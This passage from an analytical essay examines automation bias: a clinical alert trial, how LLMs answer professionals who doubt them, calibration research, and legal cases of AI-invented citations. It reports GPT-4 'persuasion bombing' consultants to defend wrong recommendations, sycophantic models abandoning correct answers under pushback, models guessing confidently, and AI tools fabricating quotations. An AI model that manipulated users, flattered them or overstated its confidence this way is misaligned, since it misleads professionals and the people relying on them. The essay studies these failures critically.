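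Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the tool's last response about any part of it was red. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so the clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. Clinicians had also often ignored correct advice from an earlier version of the tool.

Some of this neglect happened because the alerts were slow and did not always appear. Penda made the tool faster, asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

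Even then, clinicians may have left many alerts unresolved. By the end of the study, about 35% of visits with the tool started red and 20% were left in red. If all the visits left in red had also started red, clinicians left 57% of the visits that started red unresolved (20 ÷ 35). The true share is probably lower, because some visits turn red only later.

### Whether the alerts deserved attention

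To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often they found an error, broken down by the tool's last response, including responses hidden from the clinicians without access.

| Last response | Errors in tests ordered | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
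| Yellow | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were about twice as common after a red light as after a green one. For tests, error rates did not clearly differ between the colours. A clinician with well-calibrated trust would therefore pay close attention to a red light about diagnosis or treatment and much less to one about tests.

She would also keep thinking about the treatment when the light was green, because a third of the treatments given a green light still had errors. She would not change her diagnosis just because the light was red, since the physicians found no diagnostic error in 54% of the visits that ended with a red light for diagnosis. One clinician complained that the tool gave her a red light for prescribing an injection even after she had documented that the patient was vomiting everything, and she may well have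 been right to leave the alert red.

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors once Penda had started coaching them. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. The study's figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. During the first month, when clinicians mostly left the alerts unresolved, the reductions were only 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, and could be due to chance.

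The tool seems to have helped more when clinicians relied on it more. But Penda also improved the tool during the first month, so part of the later gain may have come from better and faster alerts.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, so preventing each error took roughly 48 extra minutes. That time is well spent if the error would have harmed a patient, but not if it was only an unnecessary vitamin. The same extra minutes also prevented some diagnostic errors, which makes them more worthwhile.

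We don't know how much patients benefited. About a week later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda had outcomes for fewer than 40% of patients. The physicians judged only the written notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. The physicians also agreed with one another only moderately better than chance would predict. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

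Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. In three of them, the clinician had the tool, and its red or yellow alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these three, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen and another breathing assessment. This was in the first weeks, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. None of the reports described harm caused by the tool's advice, though staff may not notice when a clinician follows a plausible but wrong suggestion.

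### The same clinicians in a survey, a log and an audit

Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered Penda's survey, and all 36 said that the tool improved their care. Clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses and approved of 94.5% of those. These opinions would not have revealed that clinicians left a fifth of their visits in red.

Penda's log recorded neglected alerts but not why clinicians neglected them. A clinician might have missed the alert, dismissed it without reading it, or read it and reasonably disagreed. The log also doesn't show why other clinicians complied. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits in red. They might have considered every alert carefully, or they might have changed whatever the tool flagged, and Penda's coaching rewarded both.

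In the physicians' ratings, acting on the alerts was associated with better decisions on average, but blind trust in a mostly reliable tool would produce the same result.

To detect blind trust from its records, a hospital would need to check whether people look at the evidence more often when they have more reason to. Suppose the pharmacist's software records whether she opens the blood results before approving a dose.

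| | Pharmacist | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Says in a survey that important doses need checking | Yes | Yes |
| Approves the recommendation | 95% | 97% |
| Opens the blood results for a routine adult dose | 20% | 15% |
| Opens them for a newborn | 90% | 15% |
| Opens them when a second program disagrees | 95% | 20% |
| Harmful doses reported this month | 0 | 0 |

The pharmacist and her colleague have similar survey answers, approval rates and harm reports. They also check routine doses about equally often, and both may be right to check so few. But when the patient is a newborn or another program gives a different recommendation, the pharmacist checks much more often, while her colleague barely changes his behaviour. This is good evidence that he trusts the software blindly, unless he checks in a way the software does not record, such as phoning the laboratory.

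The hospital should compare the two before it rewards people for opening the results. Once the colleague knows that the hospital is counting how many he opens, he can open every result without reading it, just as Penda's clinicians could have edited their notes until the light turned green.

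## How AI systems respond when a professional doubts them

Asking an LLM whether it is sure is often the easiest way to check its answer. A pharmacist who doubts a recommended dose can type "Are you sure?" faster than she can open the blood results. But the reply helps her judge the dose only if the LLM keeps its answer more often when the dose is right than when it is wrong.

### What a reply can tell her

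Suppose an LLM recommends 100 doses, of which 80 are right, and the pharmacist questions every one. The table compares a model that always defends its answers, one that always withdraws them, and one that usually defends right answers and withdraws wrong ones.

| Model | Right doses defended | Wrong doses defended | Defended doses that are right | Withdrawn doses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
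| Always defends | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | None withdrawn |
| Always gives in | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | None defended | 20% |
| Discriminates | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 90% | 75% |

If the model always defends its doses when questioned, the chance that a dose is right is still 80% after the reply, however convincing the reply sounds. The chance is also still 80% if the model always withdraws the dose, so the professional would be unwise to reject a dose because the model withdrew it.

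The professional can use the discriminating model's responses to decide which doses to check. The 16 doses it withdraws include 12 of the 20 errors, whereas checking 16 doses at random would find about three. But it also defends the other 8 wrong doses, so its defence doesn't prove that a dose is right.

The discriminating model defends 95% of correct doses and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its defence raises the odds that a dose is correct from 4:1 to 9.5:1. If a model backed down half the time whether or not the dose was correct, its defence would leave the odds at 4:1.

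When a clinician questions a dose that a model recommended, the reply may contain a fact she can check, which is useful even if the model would have defended any dose. She may also have information the model lacks, such as a laboratory's correction to the patient's blood results, and a good model should reconsider when she provides it. It has much less reason to change its answer if she only says that she doesn't believe it.

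### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happens when professionals question an LLM. They examined conversations between GPT-4 and consultants at Boston Consulting Group, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers works.

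The consultants had to recommend which of three brands a fictional company should invest in, based on a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The task came from a larger experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, whose designers wanted a problem that consultants could solve but GPT-4 would struggle with. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when simply given all the material.

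Accounts of the study differ on how many consultants took part. An abstract of *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026, Harvard Business Review) gives 244, while Walsh gives 72. Both figures are probably right, because 244 consultants in the larger experiment had access to GPT-4 for this task, and the 72 seem to be those who tried to validate its output.

Walsh also reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. These more likely came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 prompts each, than from the 72 alone. Consultants spent about 28 minutes each on the task, so the 72 would have had to send about 60 prompts each, or one every 28 seconds. Fortune (2026) similarly reports nearly 5,000 interactions for the 244.

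The consultants challenged GPT-4 by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing with it. The researchers then classified the persuasive tactics in its replies under the three headings of classical rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility included showing calculations, apologising for errors while treating them as minor, and suggesting that the consultant had failed to provide some data.
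- Appeals to logic included comparisons, precise figures and new ways of framing the analysis that supported the original conclusion.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant ("You are correct in your assessment"), echoing her language, and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

GPT-4 tended to respond to a first challenge with more statistics and information to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and then a wider mix of appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, adds that so much unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their expert judgement.

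According to Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, all 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's answers led to escalation. If that is right, GPT-4 behaved like the model in the table that always defends its answers. But the researchers chose the task, which had only one right answer, because GPT-4 usually got it wrong. The study therefore shows little about how GPT-4 responded when consultants challenged a right answer.

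An analyst defending a correct recommendation would also show her calculations, compare the options and acknowledge a fair point. The classification would count these as appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, although there is nothing wrong with them. To judge the defence, we need to know whether the figures were true and supported the conclusion, which the classification does not show.

### Whether the persuasion worked

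GPT-4 made the consultants less accurate. In the larger experiment, 84.5% of those who worked without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but the introduction clearly did not fix the loss of accuracy.

Persuasion may explain only part of this loss. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes a companion study of the same task, in which 27% of the 244 consultants handed nearly all of the work to GPT-4. About 44% of that group accepted its output unchanged, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Someone who never questions a wrong answer can get the task wrong without any persuasion.

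Another 60% worked with GPT-4 in a continuous back-and-forth, and 14% asked it only for specific help. One consultant in the 14% group asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. This group made the most accurate recommendations, perhaps because its members formed their own conclusions and had no AI recommendation to argue about. But better analysts may have been more likely to choose this way of working.

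Researchers could measure the effect of persuasion by showing every consultant the same wrong recommendation, then randomly assigning some to question GPT-4 about it and others to reread the interview notes. If the first group kept the wrong answer more often, questioning GPT-4 would be a worse check than rereading the notes. Adding a third group that did neither would let researchers test whether questioning GPT-4 was worse than not checking at all.

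### Objections to the study

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the researchers' theory of rhetoric and the AI they studied are outdated. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He compares GPT-4 to a student defending his work against a professor. In his view, LLMs imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer.

His point about the model's age is strong. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, and developers have since changed both the models and how they train them. The study cannot show how an LLM released in 2026 will respond to a professional's doubts.

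His doubt about the correct answer is less convincing. The larger experiment scored the choice of brand as right or wrong, and 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose the brand that counted as right. They could all share a blind spot, since they work for the same firm, but such strong agreement suggests that the case had a reasonably clear solution.

Downes may also be right that asking an LLM to validate its answer invites it to defend that answer. A professional who wants to know whether the answer is wrong might learn more by asking what evidence would count against it and then looking for that evidence herself.

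Skills4Good AI shows why this matters with an invented legal example. A litigator doubts that a case supports her argument and asks the AI to double-check. It acknowledges her concern, repeats its conclusion and adds three more authorities. She then reads the original decision and finds that it covers only consumer contracts, while hers is commercial. She now has four authorities to check instead of one, and reading the original decision still settles the question.

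The researchers recommend checking outside the conversation and using other LLMs as critics. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, likewise suggest a separate session, a second model or another reviewer. A new session removes the earlier argument, unless the professional pastes it in, but it doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's training. A second model may share those mistakes.

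### Giving in to a user who is wrong

An LLM may also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy. If the pharmacist wrongly thinks a dose is too high and the model agrees, its agreement looks like a second opinion but only repeats her mistake.

In a well-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, calling it "overly flattering or agreeable" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI blamed too much training on short-term user feedback, especially thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users who tried it had rated it well. Ferrazzi and Smith also describe a Stanford study in which 11 AI models endorsed people's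 actions in personal conflicts much more often than other people did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested how seven models responded to persistent false claims, according to Inc. Russia. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "cheese is green" and "coffee stunts growth", and repeated each one up to 50 times in a conversation. GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Overall, it agreed in 12.3% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 0.08%. Kurir's *Sedam AI modela prošlo neobičan test* reports that some models alternated between rejecting and accepting a claim within the same conversation.

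The researchers then tried 33 increasingly forceful arguments, ending in insults. Most models agreed less often than under simple repetition, and GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often replied sarcastically, so the researchers could not always tell whether it really agreed. A model's response to one kind of pressure therefore does not reliably predict its response to another.

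Professionals are more likely to be wrong about obscure facts than obvious ones. Models were about 1.4 times as likely to accept the more ambiguous statements as the others, since these made up 18% of the test but 23.4% of the cases of agreement. Specialist claims might be harder still, but the test used general-knowledge statements and models that are now old.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) included medical questions in *SycEval*, a test of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They challenged right answers with wrong ones and wrong answers with right ones. The models moved to a right answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make the models abandon a right answer. A professional who misremembers a guideline may therefore get more agreement by naming it than by just saying she disagrees.

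For more recent models, the blog Plausibly Wrong describes an April 2026 Anthropic study of how people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude's sycophancy rate was 9%, but it rose to 18% when users pushed back. People may push back more in conversations where sycophancy is harder to avoid, so the pushback may not have caused the whole increase. The rates also concern personal advice, and Claude may respond differently when a lawyer disputes its reading of a statute.

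These results are consistent with the consultants' experience. GPT-4 sounded sycophantic when it told them they were right, but it kept its recommendation. An LLM can agree with the user in tone while defending its answer, or politely disagree and then change the figure without saying so. The pharmacist has to compare the dose before and after her question to find out whether the LLM changed it.

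A hospital could test how a model responds to doubt using 200 old cases, in half of which the model's first answer is right. For each case, it could compare the model's responses to a neutral request to check the dose and to a firm statement that the dose is wrong. Suppose the model defends 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones after the neutral request, but 50% of both after the firm statement. Only the reply to the neutral request would then help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing only wrong answers would miss this, because a model that always gave in would get a perfect score.

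### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A pharmacist can also ask the model how sure it is. As with confidence scores on a screen, the answer helps only if the model's stated confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that, after its initial training on text, GPT-4 assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the possible answers on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Further training that made it more useful as an assistant also made its calibration worse. These probabilities may differ from the confidence the model expresses in words.

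In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues asked 12 LLMs to answer clinical questions and state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and averaged a little over 60% confidence. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was right 46% of the time but averaged about 75%. No model's average confidence was more than 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a physician could not have learned much from it about whether an answer was right.

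*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains why models state false answers so confidently. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only guess at those that appeared once or never in its training data. Developers judge models mainly by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns none.

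One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer, and to set the penalty for errors based on that threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. At 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 3). The model therefore scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

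OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older o4-mini, although o4-mini scores slightly higher on a test that counts only right answers. The newer model would have given a professional fewer answers, but more reliable ones. The models differ in many ways, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding uncertainty.

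Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward more directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained models to give an answer together with a confidence score, and rewarded them as follows, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)².

Under the new reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%. The average score is highest when the model is as accurate as possible and its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made the models' calibration worse. The new reward improved calibration without making the models less accurate.

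Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since built a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining. At the benchmark's release in November 2025, only three of the models tested scored above zero, so nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models may do much better. A positive score doesn't show that a model declines when it should, because a model that answered every question and got 60% right would score 20 out of 100.

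### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the December 2025 edition of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. From best to worst, it ranks the possible responses as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Tests that give no points for "I don't know" do not reward models for giving no answer instead of a wrong one, or for hedging a wrong answer.

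OpenAI also asks its models not to flatter users, agree with them all the time, or change the facts in an answer because of how someone phrases a question. It tells them not to manipulate people or leave out information to serve an agenda of their own. A model that followed these instructions would not agree that a correct dose was wrong just because a pharmacist sounded annoyed.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It may try to change someone's mind with evidence and sound arguments, but may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By this standard, GPT-4's replies to the consultants would be acceptable when they showed a correct calculation, but not when they offered reassurance to win acceptance for a weak recommendation.

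Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It accepts some dependence on AI, just as people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia they cannot check, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. But a trainee pharmacist who wants to learn how to adjust doses may benefit more from help with the reasoning.

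These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not do so. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models not to be sycophantic, two months before the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, and three months later reported that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. The documents may still have made both companies' models less sycophantic. To find out, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, one with the instructions and one without, and challenge both about the same right and wrong answers.

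## Professional failures and the legal duty to check

Even if developers made their models much better at indicating uncertainty, the professional who signs a document would still be responsible for its contents. Court and government records describe how professionals came to sign work containing invented sources. Unlike most experiments, these records show what people did under real deadlines, but they include only the failures that somebody noticed.

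### A trusted research tool and invented quotations

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponent and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

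Even lawyers who have heard of *Mata* can be wrong to feel safer with a product built for legal research. One example is *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing against a sentence increase imposed for his leading role. His court-appointed lawyer had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

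The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. It said there was no evidence in another case that the defendant had supervised anyone, but he had admitted doing so.

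The draft was believable because the tool came from a reputable supplier, the cases were real, and the quotations supported the argument. To check it, the lawyer only had to open the sources and look for the quoted words. He admitted that he had not reviewed the draft properly and said he was unfamiliar with the program. His unfamiliarity may explain why he did not expect invented quotations, but it was also a reason to check more carefully.

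He spent six hours adding to what the AI gave him. But a lawyer can spend hours improving the argument around a quotation without asking whether the quotation is genuine, so a record of time spent on AI output would be a poor measure of how well someone checked it.

The court removed Farris's lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges added that lawyers need to know how AI tools can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

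### References that an AI tool completed

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Emails that DEWR later released show that an official looked at the references on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due. The official listed nine broken links as "formatting issues". A broken link is weak evidence that a source is invented, because web pages often move, but it is a reason to look for the source.

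In August, a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in the report. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

The false references were believable because they named real authors and a real publisher, gave exact page numbers, and appeared among many genuine references. In one of its later checks, the department reviewed 44 footnotes containing 45 entries and marked 32 entries as accurate and 13 as needing review. Some of the 13 had only minor faults, such as a wrong date, but the department could not find four of the works, and another was one of the books that Crawford said did not exist.

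A random check of the 45 entries would have had a 46% chance of including at least one of those five if it covered five entries, and a 73% chance if it covered ten. Either the consultants or the department could have done this check before publication.

Deloitte used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, according to a September 2025 letter from DEWR. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code, but said Deloitte had not told it that AI caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

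The letters do not explain why nobody at Deloitte caught the false references. Staff may have thought that completing a citation was clerical work that needed no expert review. But someone has to look up a missing title or page number, and an LLM that does not have it may make up a plausible one.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release about a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The firm issued a corrected report in September, and DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

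Deloitte said that none of its findings or recommendations had changed. This may well be right, since the findings also drew on interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the code. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review behind that assurance, and readers who had relied on the references could not easily tell which conclusions still had support.

### A court order with invented facts

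Judges and their clerks, who are supposed to catch errors in other people's documents, can also introduce them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a challenge to a Mississippi law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. A federal judge's order against the law cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified the parties, included invented parts of the law's text and attributed statements to people who did not exist.

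The court said that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the draft should never have been issued. Dechert does not report why the clerk or the judge failed to catch the errors. The draft presumably looked like an ordinary court order, and a judge has reason to expect that a clerk who drafts an order has read the case file. The names of the parties and witnesses could have been corrected from the file, and only the invented appeal decision needed a search elsewhere.

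The district court called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its core reasoning. The Fifth Circuit, the region's appeals court, disagreed in October 2026. It cancelled the judge's later injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge.

Professionals can also misuse AI without believing it too readily. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking the facts would not have fixed the statement, because the court needed the mother's own account of the harm.

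### Why a count of failures cannot measure blind trust

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

Many of the people in the collection are not professionals. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Lee (2026), a British barrister, keeps a separate collection of confirmed and suspected cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to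 lawyers, but warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

We can't turn the count into a rate because nobody knows how many court documents people have prepared with AI, including those with no errors. The 587 entries would be about 0.6% of the total if American lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents, and about 0.006% if they had filed 10 million.

The count also leaves out errors that nobody notices. In 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, admitted citing two nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that both citations had been put before the court at an earlier stage without anyone noticing they were fake. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that in *Lacey v.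 State Farm*, a 2025 American case, a retired judge overseeing part of the dispute at first believed some invented citations and almost included them in an order.

Even a complete count of invented citations would not measure blind trust. It could include a lawyer who nearly always checks but lapsed once, and miss one who never checks but whose AI tool happened to be right.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible, and that he did not think there were many cases overall. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months. But even if cases are really falling, more lawyers could be stopping their checks, as in this invented example.

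| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents drafted with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts containing an invented citation | 10% | 2% |
| Drafts that lawyers file unchecked | 20% | 60% |
| Filed errors that a court notices | 50% | 50% |
| Cases in the database | 1,000 | 600 |

The count falls by 40% even though lawyers file three times as many unchecked drafts. To measure the problem more directly, researchers could take a random sample of court documents, look up every citation, and ask the lawyers whether they used AI and what they checked.

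### Where the rules draw the line

Professionals can generally use AI advice under the rules that apply to them, but they are expected to make the decision themselves. The exact requirements vary from rule to rule.

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister had cited a homelessness case that did not exist, using a reference number that belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. The High Court of England and Wales said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the accuracy of that research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using it to advise a client or argue in court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty.

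Under this rule, a lawyer may use an AI tool to find a case, but she needs to confirm its contents before relying on it. The High Court also quoted guidance for judges, which describes AI as a poor way to find new information that a person cannot verify independently, but potentially useful for reminding her of material she would recognise as correct. That is sensible, although she may also accept a mistake in the AI's output because she already believes it.

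The American Bar Association is more flexible. Its 2024 opinion on generative AI, as quoted by Vaquill, makes the level of verification depend on the tool and the task. This fits the earlier argument that the value of a check depends on the error rate and the stakes, but it leaves each lawyer to judge both.

A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The pharmacist's software might qualify if it showed her the kidney result and the dosing rule it had applied, but not if it showed only a dose and a confidence score.

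The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees a single recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, so it matters more that they can review its basis. The FDA also recognises that clinicians may not have time to do this when a decision is urgent.

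People who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. Displaying reasons may even discourage checking, since Lane's evaluators were more likely to comply with an LLM's advice when they were shown reasons. The exemption determines how the FDA treats the software, which does not become a medical device just because a clinician never looks at the reasons.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the duties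 for high-risk systems, and the first will apply from December 2027.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check a particular recommendation. It makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. In most such cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a developer could satisfy Article 14 even if the person overseeing the system approved every recommendation.

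Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since the physicians in Qazi's first trial had completed an AI course and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 also would not have prevented most of the failures described above, even in the EU, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended to help judges research the law, but generally not private lawyers' research tools or software for formatting a consultant's references.

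### What a duty to check assumes

A duty to check helps only if the professional has enough time, enough skill and access to the evidence. The time needed depends on what counts as a check. Suppose a lawyer's brief cites 30 cases and the checks take the hypothetical times below.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Time per case | Time for 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | The case does not exist | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
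| Search for the quotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Read the decision | The case does not support the argument | 20 minutes | 10 hours |

Looking up the references would have revealed the invented case in *Ayinde* but none of the errors in *Farris*, where every source was real. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new American court rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer might think she had complied after looking up the references and quotations. The Sixth Circuit also expects lawyers to verify the propositions they take from a case, which can mean reading the decision.

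A strict duty to check makes sense partly because much of the harm from a lawyer's error falls on other people. Farris's appeal took longer, and the judges had to investigate his lawyer's work. A lawyer who considered only her own interests might skip the checking, since ten hours of reading could use up all the time that AI saved.

Errors are also common enough to justify a lot of checking. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by the UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer would need evidence before assuming that hers does.

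Skill is harder to require by rule. A trainee lawyer can confirm that a case exists but miss that it doesn't support her argument. The early-stage radiology residents in Turkey had a similar problem. They doubted the AI's wrong estimates but often followed them. A rule that requires a "competent" reviewer therefore needs to specify competence at finding the AI's errors, which an employer could test with old cases.

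Access to the evidence varies even more. The *Mata* lawyers turned to ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, now offers for this purpose. A doctor who receives a risk score based on thousands of image features has no similar record to consult. She can examine the image or order another test, but she cannot retrace how the system reached the score. For such systems, testing before use has to provide much of the assurance that checking provides for a citation.

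### Who should take the blame

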